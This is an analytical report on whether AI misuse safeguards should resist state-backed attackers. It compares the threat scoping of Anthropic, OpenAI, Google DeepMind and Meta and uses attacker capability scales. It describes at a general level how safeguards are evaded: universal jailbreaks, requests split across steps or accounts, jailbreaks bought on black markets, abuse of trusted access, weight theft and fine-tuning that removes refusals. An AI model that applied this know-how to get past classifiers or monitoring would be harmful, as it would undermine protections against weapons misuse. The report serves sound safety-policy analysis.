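# Whether AI misuse safeguards should be designed to withstand state-backed attackers

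## Misuse safeguards and the attackers they might face

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or detects users who try to get harmful help from an AI model, such as instructions for a biological weapon or working code for a cyberattack. No safeguard stops everyone. A filter that stops one student for a month might delay twenty paid engineers for only an afternoon, so a developer has to specify whom the filter should stop before anyone can judge whether it works.

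An attacker model is a set of stated assumptions about who will attack a safeguard and with what skill, money, time and access. Many developers design and test against individuals and small groups. They leave out government weapons and intelligence programs, relying on the protection of the model itself and on other governments to deal with these. Anthropic, for example, designed its 2025 weapons safeguards against non-state attackers. Critics object that this approach neglects attackers between lone amateurs and governments, such as state-armed militias and terrorist groups with money.

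Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first writes down what its safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers it has in mind and any assumptions about them. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans re-tests and decides whether the evidence is enough. Zhang (2026) goes further in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, arguing that nobody can reliably interpret a test result, or compare it with another laboratory's, unless the attacker is specified.

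Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026 and found that they varied in how precisely they described attackers. Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all, and some others used phrases like "well-resourced" without giving a sum. Testers need these details because the number of attempts they should allow a model at a task, such as five or a hundred, depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

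### The layers of a safeguard

Developers combine several safeguards in the hope that one will stop what another misses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a combination for an imaginary developer. The developer first asks users for proof of identity, as a bank does, so that someone who loses one account cannot simply open another. A classifier, a separate model that blocks requests and answers on forbidden subjects, then screens each request. Requests that get through reach the assistant, which has been trained to refuse questions on those subjects (refusal training). A second classifier reads the question and the answer together and can still block the reply.

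Monitoring relies on the record of blocked requests. The hypothetical developer suspends, then bans, users who make repeated suspicious requests, and in serious enough cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders for new jailbreaks (methods of getting past safeguards) and retrains its models on them every 24 hours. It buys jailbreaks on black markets too, once the price drops to what an amateur might pay, so its purchasing also rests on an assumption about who the attacker is. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most questions in a field. Without one, an attacker may need a new jailbreak for each of the many questions a weapons project involves.

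Each layer has known weaknesses. The US standards agency NIST warned in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply once a user rewords the request. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes how an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps, or spread the steps over several accounts, to evade language models instructed to act as classifiers.

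Vaccine researchers and security testers need some of what the classifiers block, so a developer may vet them and unlock it only for them, an arrangement called trusted access. The Forum suggests that developers require these users to have good security, because an attacker could otherwise break into their systems and use their access.

To test the stack of safeguards, a developer pays a red team to try to get past them and explain how it did so. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give the red team at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. The developer may then set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Both the testing and the safety case depend on which attackers the developer has in mind, since an intelligence service would have different access from a student. NIST also points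 out that a company may lack the time, infrastructure or rare expertise to imitate a serious attacker.

### Guarding the weights

These layers mostly depend on the model running on machines the developer controls. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it with no classifier, log or account to ban. Refusal training remains in the copied weights, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it. The evaluation non-profit METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and treated deployment safeguards and weight security as separate elements. According to METR, the safeguards work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

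RAND (2024), the American research organisation, estimated that a thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text. Its report covers theft and expressly excludes misuse of a model through its normal interface. The AI Security Institute's principles cover such misuse but not theft.

Even within one company's policy, a plan to protect model weights from states does not show whether misuse safeguards are meant to withstand them. According to extracts collected by METR, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wants its second security level to stop state-sponsored attackers from stealing its model weights. But the only person G42 describes in its threshold for biological weapons has no more than an introductory background in biology.

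### From novice to state program

The best-known scale of attackers comes from work on securing model weights, in which RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity". Google DeepMind and Magic both refer to this scale in their policies, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the theft of research know-how.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
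|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
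| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The scale measures skill at breaking into an organisation. A gifted microbiologist who cannot hack belongs in the bottom category, though she may be a far more dangerous user of a model than the professional hacker in the category above. For misuse, it makes more sense to assess each of the attacker's features separately. Zhang uses six: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

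A novice has little or no training in the relevant field and little money. Clymer and colleagues cap the novice's budget at $30,000, assume the novice works alone, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks. A novice probably has one or two accounts and struggles to get another after a ban. They have almost no chance of stealing the model's weights unless the company makes a bad mistake, such as leaving a password exposed.

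A skilled individual has more expertise than a novice but often few other advantages. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who acts alone, has less than $1,000, and can use a shared university laboratory for several months. This attacker has no more accounts than the novice, but a genuine university post could help them pass the vetting for trusted access. If the individual works for the AI company, inside access can partly make up for a lack of money. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same category as criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment.

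An organised group can divide the work, with one member on jailbreaks and another in the laboratory, and can carry on after a failure or an arrest. It can also spread its questions across its members' real identities. Such a group need not be rich. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000, and puts the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $900,000 in 2026 prices. A group with money can also try to bribe or blackmail an employee. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about stealing know-how rated approaches through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

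State proxies are the hardest attackers to classify. A state proxy is an armed group, company or criminal crew that acts for a government without belonging to it. Its own staff and funds may resemble those of any other organised group, and the money, training, equipment and safe haven it gets from its sponsor vary from job to job. RAND lists well-resourced terrorist organisations under OC3 and state-sponsored groups under OC4, so the same militia could fall under either. A developer that sees only accounts and questions may be unable to tell which applies. The wider term "state-backed attacker" covers state programs, proxies, and any other group or person that a government funds, directs or equips.

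A state program has its own scientists, so it depends less on a model for basic knowledge than other attackers do. It can work on an attack for years. It can issue genuine identity papers and set up real companies, which gives it about as many plausible accounts as it wants. It can also send a trained candidate to apply for a job at the developer. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, of which eight are probably out of reach for anyone in the three lower categories of attacker but feasible for one or both of the upper two. A state would not have to pay the full price of such an attack each time, because it can reuse the tools it builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an estimate that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

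### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Its size depends largely on the attacker's prior knowledge, as Zhang argues, because that knowledge determines how much help the attacker needs from the model to reach their goal. Experts may get less from a model than novices do, since they need something closer to a fast colleague than a teacher.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the larger uplift need not bring the larger danger. Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of making a toxic agent alone and a 5.1% chance with the model, and that the agent would injure 100 people. Suppose an expert team has a 40% chance alone and a 42% chance with the model, and that its weapon would injure 10,000. The added harm that one should expect from each attempt is the rise in the chance of success multiplied by the number of people hurt:

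- novice: 0.05 × 100 = 5 people
- expert team: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 people

The model raises the novice's chances about fiftyfold and the team's by only a twentieth, yet its help to the team does forty times as much damage. The two totals match if there are forty novices for every expert team, and novices become the larger problem if there are more. Reasonable estimates of these numbers can differ widely, and nobody has good data on most of them.

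Anthropic distinguishes two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers people with basic training who make known weapons, and CB-2 covers better-resourced teams that make novel ones. A safeguard adequate for CB-1 may be much too weak for CB-2.

### Three questions about states

People who argue about whether misuse safeguards should withstand state-backed attackers often conflate three questions: whether a safeguard can stop a state program, whether anyone should require it to, and whether testers should report how it performs against one, regardless of the standard it must meet.

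Whether a safeguard can withstand a state-backed attacker is an engineering question, and the evidence comes from red-team results and past incidents. Deciding whether to require that level of protection also involves weighing its drawbacks and who is responsible for providing it. Stricter classifiers may block more honest biologists, and governments have ways of dealing with other governments that companies lack. Developers can report test results before either question is settled. A crash laboratory can publish how a car performs at twice the legal test speed, and the car may still go on sale. Similarly, a developer could disclose that a team of experts with fifty accounts bypassed its safeguards in nine days, and still release the model because its standard covered only novices.

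The answers need not agree. Someone may believe that no safeguard will stop a determined state and still want those nine days on the record, while someone else may think engineers could build one that strong but object to the price. A developer that calls state actors out of scope may mean that it cannot stop them, that stopping them is someone else's job, or only that it has not tested against them.

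## Anthropic's 2025 weapons safeguards and their limit to non-state attackers

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it excluded the most determined state programs from the threats its safeguards were meant to stop, reasoning that the model would be of little use to them. The safeguards are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a pair of standards the company had written in advance for models that could help amateurs build weapons.

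Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applies a deployment standard and a security standard once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy measures this help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding, up to a year, and no specialist knowledge at the start. The deployment standard requires measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability, and the security standard deals with theft of the model's weights.

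Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), those who used Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. The ratio of about 2.5 fell a little short of Anthropic's mark of 2.8 for ASL-3, and every participant made critical errors. The company applied the standards anyway, as a precaution.

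### Where the exclusion of states stands

In its announcement, Anthropic described ASL-3 as a higher level of defence "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers", and applied the phrase to deployment and security alike. The detailed list of attackers, however, belongs only to the security standard. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic undertook to protect the weights against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It included state programs too, as long as they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It then placed two groups out of scope:

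- "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example with new methods of attack or through a compromised insider
- "a small number (~10) of non-state actors with state-level resourcing or backing", provided they can develop new attacks that exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker)

Anthropic did not name the ten. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic released with the model, more bluntly puts "nation-state attackers" out of scope for security and keeps only "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" in scope.

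The deployment standard has no such list. Its red-teaming requirement refers to attackers with "realistic access levels and resources", which could include states. The limit on the misuse side comes instead from the policy's table of thresholds, where Anthropic describes the two standards as protection against "misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries". In February 2026, Anthropic made the limit explicit in an appendix to its Risk Report, which excluded targeted state programs, the ten or so state-backed groups and sophisticated insiders from both the goal of resisting misuse and the goal of protecting the weights.

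The list fits misuse badly because Anthropic wrote it with hackers in mind. A militia that receives money and laboratory equipment from a government stays in scope unless it can also develop zero-day attacks, though asking a chatbot about pathogens doesn't require that skill. A government scientist who opens an ordinary account uses neither a new method of attack nor an insider, and it is unclear whether opening the account counts as specifically targeting Anthropic.

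Anthropic excluded these attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to their ability to do harm. The exclusion is therefore justified only if the testing is reliable. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next standard up, ASL-4. By February 2026, Anthropic was giving a different reason for leaving nation-state attackers out of its weight security, saying that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If a model becomes useful to a state's weapons scientists, the 2025 reason will no longer apply. That would leave only the 2026 reason, which amounts to an admission that Anthropic could not promise to keep a state out.

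### From version 2.0 to version 2.2

The limit to non-state attackers predates Opus 4. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, called for some defence of the weights against state-level attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, limited both ASL-3 standards to "non-state adversaries" and introduced the list of attackers in and out of scope. The only threshold that mentioned states was the one for automated AI research, where Anthropic expected to need protection against weight theft by states.

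Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, kept the exclusions and added a threshold, a forerunner of CB-2, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons. Such a model would need ASL-4 protections for both deployment and security. Anthropic thus expected to need stronger misuse safeguards one day because of state programs. It had not yet publicly defined those safeguards, and version 2.2 did not define them either.

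Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4, and widened the exclusion of insiders. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders, as well as any employee who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

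That argument holds for a threat that grows with the number of people who have access, but not for a state program, which needs only one employee willing to take a copy of the weights.

### The attacker behind the misuse safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is about non-experts who spend weeks or months on a weapon and need "substantial and persistent guidance" from the model, over dozens of queries. Such attackers are so unlike a state that Anthropic hardly needed to exclude states from its misuse analysis by name. It arrived at this description after consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of outside experts.

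Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because the attackers it had in mind would need to ask dozens of different questions. It called a universal jailbreak "highly effective" if the answers also stayed detailed and correct. The company worried most about those that anyone could find with an internet search, since many of them defeated the refusal training of most AI models at the time.

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the deployment measures were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. By February 2026, the company had named this threat model CB-1, limited it to known weapons and given priority to agents that could cause a pandemic.

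A state program has its own virologists and may want only the few answers they cannot supply, so a jailbreak that works on just a few questions could be enough. Anthropic provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, which considered only attackers who consult the model for weeks. It accepted that its protection was weaker against anyone who needed little guidance, and that it could not be confident how likely such cases were, even among novices. The classifiers screen government scientists' questions too, so they would still hinder a state program, but Anthropic did not claim strong assurance about how much.

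### Seven routes to lasting help

The safeguards report covers seven ways an attacker might get persistent help from the model. Anthropic treated the first as the main threat and the other six as unlikely. It was judging them for the non-expert described above, so the last column, on state programs, is not the company's assessment.

| Route | Why Anthropic thought it rare or unlikely | Could a state program use it? |
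|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expected to notice and repair them quickly | Yes, like anyone else |
| 2. The attacker finds a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online | Yes, with a full-time team that keeps its results secret |
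| 3. The attacker gets a secret jailbreak from someone else, for instance on the black market | The seller would have to deal only with buyers who keep quiet, and the purchase itself could expose the attacker | Yes, and it could pay more than the bounty |
| 4. The attacker abuses trusted access | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use, watches for leaked credentials and sets security requirements | Yes, through a real institute or by hacking an approved customer |
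| 5. The attacker steals the weights | Security controls make theft very hard for "the vast majority of attackers" | Yes, if it is among the capable few that the security standard leaves out |
| 6. A thief steals the weights and makes an unguarded model widely available | The thief would have to do so without Anthropic noticing and shutting the model down | Yes, by using the thief's version |
| 7. The attacker asks harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block this | Yes, and its experts could put the pieces together |

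A state could use all seven routes, and several of Anthropic's reasons are weaker against a state. The reasons for routes 2 and 3 depend on a lone attacker probably not finding a jailbreak before the many other people looking for one, and on Anthropic being able to fix the vulnerability once one of them reports it. An intelligence service could employ many people to search, and it would have no reason to post or sell what they found, so the vulnerability might remain unfixed for longer.

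Even a jailbreak that a state kept secret might stop working, because Anthropic found that training against one family of jailbreaks can also block others that its staff have never seen. A weapons program that relied on the model for months would have to keep finding new jailbreaks, but one that wanted only a few answers could get them before its jailbreak was blocked.

### Red-team results and bounties

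Anthropic's best-known figures come from a public challenge to get past an earlier set of classifiers, which were trained to block questions about chemical weapons. To show that a jailbreak was universal, a participant had to get sufficiently detailed answers to eight such questions. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they needed 50 on average.

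Even participants who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's.

An automatic grader provided the feedback by comparing each answer with a list of the details that an unguarded model usually gives. A novice attacking the real system would have no such grader and might not be able to tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, whereas a state program's chemists could judge the answers themselves. In this respect, the challenge was closer to an attack by a state than to one by a novice. A state could also spare 50 hours, which is a little over one working week for one employee.

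The jailbroken answers also tended to be worse than those of an unguarded model. They averaged 6.0 points on the sixth question, against the unguarded model's 9.6, though they did slightly better on the second, with 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic thought much of the difference arose because participants moved on as soon as they had passed, so the scores probably understate what a patient attacker could extract.

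For the release of Opus 4, the company relied more on automatic tests. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 examples, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. On a collection of attacks that had worked in earlier bounty testing, the new system scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the 3,000 hours of testing. These results show resistance to jailbreaks Anthropic already had, but they are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who invents new ones. Anthropic also cautioned that the deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and might be less robust.

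Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It split 24 people with scientific or technical training but no biology experience into three equal groups and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet search group, although it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. The trial is limited evidence about jailbreaks in general because it had only eight people per group and tested one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade answers this badly. The trial also did not include the trained biologists a state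 would employ, who could spot and fill gaps in a degraded answer.

Anthropic pays bounties to keep outsiders looking for weaknesses after the release. In May 2025 it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. It calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a 50-hour job. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 hackers were taking part each month. The company recognised that the scheme works less well if somebody else would pay more for a jailbreak, and it watches black markets for signs of this. RAND assumes that a leading state-sponsored group has $10 million to spend on one operation, which is more than 200 times the top bounty.

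### "Significant obstacles" as the pass mark

Whether these results were good enough depended on what "robust to persistent attempts" meant. The policy specifies no number of hours, level of access or success rate for red-teaming, and a footnote states this explicitly. Anthropic also thought that nobody could confidently quantify the risk, so it interpreted the standard as largely qualitative. It had to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals get and use these weapons, and then put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

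Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. A stricter reading of those requirements might have delayed Opus 4.

Anthropic argued that its reading matched the purpose of the commitment. When it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it aimed to end that. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as covering every path to harm, including unlikely ones that are much harder to block, or as requiring safeguards that never fail. It rejected both readings because they would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits, and because the policy provides for repairs, which would be pointless if safeguards had to be perfect.

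The argument against requiring perfection is reasonable, because no safeguard would meet that standard and a requirement for quick repair implies that some attacks will succeed. The choice of paths is easier to dispute. Anthropic ranked them by likelihood, so an improbable attack with enormous consequences could be excluded before anyone compared the expected harm. Based on consultations with experts, the company believed that its assumptions were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk", but it kept the details of its threat models confidential.

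The pass mark also depends heavily on the attacker. A state program could easily staff the fifty hours of skilled work that would be a significant obstacle to a biology student who has never written a jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks and slow repairs by February 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. Nine months later it reported that it knew of none since the launch. Its contractors, who search private forums and black markets, had not found any there either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might just have failed to get into the right places.

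The results were worse for jailbreaks that were not public. Bounty hunters and outside red-teamers had found several, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. But these jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and the company did not publish how long. It had been much more optimistic in 2025, when a trial of its repair method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, although Anthropic had warned that deploying it could add days.

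The good news about public jailbreaks matters most when the attacker is a novice who finds them through an internet search. A state program would care more about the slow repairs, because it would have private methods and want them to last. Anthropic's bounty scheme can reveal such a method only if somebody else also finds it and reports it. In 2025 the company had also planned to look for jailbreaks by running more powerful classifiers over past conversations, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results had not been "actionable enough". That may have been sensible against amateurs, but it weakened one of the few safeguards that could have exposed an attacker who never posts, sells or reports anything.

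The 2026 report repeated the earlier list of routes, added an eighth that Anthropic blacked out, and was more cautious in some of its judgements. Anthropic had previously called it unlikely that an attacker would find a secret universal jailbreak alone. It now called this "plausible", though it added that even extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number, many of which exploited overlapping weaknesses. It described weight theft as very hard for "the majority of attackers", whereas the earlier report had said "the vast majority". It considered abuse of trusted access unlikely, "though not implausible", and expected to grant more such access. A single life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. Since November 2025, Anthropic had tied these exemptions to individual employees who needed them.

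Even so, Anthropic rated the overall risk from CB-1 as "very low but not negligible". It also judged that it met the standard it now recommends to the whole industry, which is that developers should make a strong case that using or stealing the model will not make "individual users and relatively small teams" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

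## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: the attackers they name and the case for leaving states out

Anthropic states outright that its misuse safeguards do not cover determined state programs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not, so readers have to infer the limit from two parts of each company's safety framework. The capability thresholds set out how much help a model must give, and sometimes to whom, before it needs special safeguards. The safeguard requirements set out what those safeguards must achieve. Attackers named in one part are often not mentioned in the other.

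OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own rules, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each type of danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers much of the same ground to comply with Californian and European law. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. Constantin (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, but the company still rated a new model against that framework's thresholds in September.

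| Framework | Who gains, in the chemical and biological thresholds | Who gains, in the cyber thresholds | Whom the misuse safeguards must stop | States as possible misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | High: "novice" actors; Critical: "an expert" | Silent | "Malicious users", such as professional hackers and terrorists | Silent |
| OpenAI, Governance | Tier 2: "novice actors"; Tier 3: "an expert" | Tier 2: "small organizations"; Tier 3: silent | Silent | Silent |
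| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Silent | "Threat actors", with no further description | Silent, though states come up under weight theft |
| Meta | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to "a group with extensive resources" | Silent | "Competent, incentivized adversaries" | Included in general terms, but no scenario names one |

### What the wording commits each company to

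OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making known biological or chemical weapons. It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and it describes the danger at this level as more frequent terrorism "by non-state actors". A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or can do the whole job without a human. The expert could work for a government, so only the High level is limited to non-state attackers. OpenAI had not yet defined safeguards for Critical when it wrote the framework, and it committed to halting development of any model that reached that level until it had.

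OpenAI's safeguards must address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm, a requirement that does not mention novices. One of its examples is a terrorist who asks a model to debug a biological weapon, a problem a novice is unlikely to have. Read alone, the requirement would cover a state program. But OpenAI asks only that safeguards reduce the risk attached to each threshold, and at the High threshold for biology that risk is non-state terrorism. The cyber thresholds have no such restriction, so a government's hackers could be among the attackers OpenAI has to stop. The framework does not settle whether they are. It suggests measuring red-team success "per resources" without specifying how many resources the red team should have.

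The Governance Framework describes cyber Tier 2 in nearly the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for High, but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Someone who read only one of the two documents could therefore reach a different conclusion about who the attacker is.

Cyber thresholds may not name attackers because of how security specialists analyse attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to set out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. Companies that do this will naturally ask which steps a model can perform and how well-defended a target it can break into. The answers don't depend on who is using the model, but the strength of the safeguards needed does.

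A model reaches Google's biological threshold if it gives low- and medium-resourced actors enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before a release, the company must show that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Google does not say which attackers it should consider in that assessment.

Google mentions states only when it discusses theft of the weights. It accepts that a model that greatly helps cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but it recommends a security level aimed mainly at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, because defenders could adapt after a theft and stronger security would slow innovation. It recommends the same level for biological weapons because the people likely to gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable thieves. That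 is plausible for a small terrorist cell, but a state program could be a capable thief, and it also falls outside the biological threshold. Google's position on both misuse and theft therefore depends on states gaining little from the model.

Of the three companies, Meta comes closest to including states. It considered "both state and non-state actors" when it drew up its scenarios. In the most demanding one, a group with extensive resources speeds up work on a novel biological agent. Meta also changed its test for when the strictest rules apply. The first version of its framework required a model to "uniquely enable" a scenario, but now the model need only "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor in the outcome. This makes states easier to include, because a model could well be a material factor in a government laboratory's success, even though it will rarely be the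 one thing the laboratory lacks.

Meta tests its safeguards against adversaries whose abilities "reflect the specific deployment context". If a model is available only through Meta's servers, the adversary has the best-known jailbreak techniques, and if the model can be downloaded, the adversary can also retrain it. Meta does not say how much time, how much money or how many accounts these adversaries have.

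Meta gives an example of a pass mark for BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help a weapons developer. A model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical collection of attacks. Meta may raise the mark for more capable models or riskier releases, but it does not mention a higher one for the well-resourced groups in its scenarios. It expects future versions of its framework to reflect a better understanding of catastrophic risks, "including related to state actors".

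None of the three companies publishes a full case for leaving states out, though they partly use some of the six possible arguments for it. Only one of these, that no known safeguard stops a patient and well-funded attacker, would show that designing safeguards to withstand states is impossible. The other five would show at most that this goal deserves less priority.

### States already have the experts

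A government that employs virologists and professional hackers may have little to learn from a model. If so, blocking its questions prevents little harm, and a developer would do better to focus on people who lack that expertise. In 2025, Anthropic gave this reason for leaving states out, subject to further testing. Google reasons similarly in identifying low- and medium-resourced actors as the likely beneficiaries of help with weapons. The lowest tier in OpenAI's Governance Framework includes both a model that gives experts "minor uplift" and one that is barely better than a search engine.

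OpenAI has also given the most direct reply. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that models could help people with minimal expertise and also "assist highly skilled actors in creating bioweapons". Other developers start treating help to experts as a serious risk at an earlier stage. According to METR, Microsoft rates a model as medium risk if it gives some assistance to someone with a relevant PhD who is working on a known weapon. Even a little help can do great damage if the weapon is destructive enough.

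How companies choose which dangers to track also supports leaving states out, though less obviously. OpenAI and Meta both require a danger to be "net new", meaning the outcome could not happen without AI at the same scale, by the same attacker or for the same cost. This excludes what states can already do, so anthrax production would not count for a state already capable of it. The test would still cover a state that used a model to develop an agent it couldn't otherwise make, or to produce anthrax far more cheaply.

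This argument holds only if experts gain little, and it already looks weak in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on 3 September that Astra had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

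The Critical threshold measures what a model can do, not how much it would add to an intelligence service's own work. But the Preparedness Framework describes new attacks that use zero-days as especially serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". They are scarce for governments too, because finding zero-days takes skilled people and time. A model that can search many systems at once would ease that shortage, even for an agency whose staff could have found any one of the flaws.

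This reply has less support in biology, because a weapons program also needs laboratories, materials and practical skill. OpenAI regards access to these as a real but not absolute barrier. However, a state is the attacker most likely to have all of them. A program with a well-equipped laboratory and one unsolved technical problem could need only advice.

### Novices are more numerous and harder to deter

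People with a science degree and a grievance far outnumber state weapons programs. A government also has territory, an economy and leaders to lose if others trace an attack to it, whereas someone planning to die in the attack may not care about retaliation. On this view, a safeguard does the most good when it stops the large group that nothing else restrains. OpenAI raises the point about numbers by tying its High threshold in biology to the "likelihood and frequency" of non-state terrorism. None of the three companies mentions deterrence in its misuse thresholds.

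Whether the numbers favour this conclusion depends on how much each attacker gains. In the invented example used earlier to explain uplift, a model raised an expert team's chance of success from 40% to 42%, and forty novices posed as much added danger as one such team. Suppose a better model raised the team's chance to 60% instead, and the novices' chances stayed the same:

- expert team: 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000 additional people harmed, on average
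- novice: 0.05 × 100 = 5 additional people harmed, on average
- novices needed to match one team: 2,000 ÷ 5 = 400

Novices might still be the larger problem, since there could easily be 400 of them for every team. But a developer can't know this from the head count alone. If models give experts large uplift, the argument holds only if novices outnumber experts by enough to offset it.

Deterrence is a stronger reason to leave states out when the threat is biological weapons than when it is cyberattacks. A government that released a pathogen would risk retaliation and might infect its own people. Spying on a foreign company's computers is much less risky, and governments do it constantly. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents to scout targets, break in, move through networks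 and copy data. Fear of retaliation evidently did not stop them. Even with biological weapons, deterrence discourages use more than development, and a model would help with development.

The argument for prioritizing novices also does not require a developer to exclude any group of attackers. Starting with novices is sensible when time is short, but many of the same safeguards, including classifiers, work against both novices and experts. A company can direct its next spending at novices and still measure how well the resulting safeguards work against experts.

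### No known safeguard stops a patient, well-funded attacker

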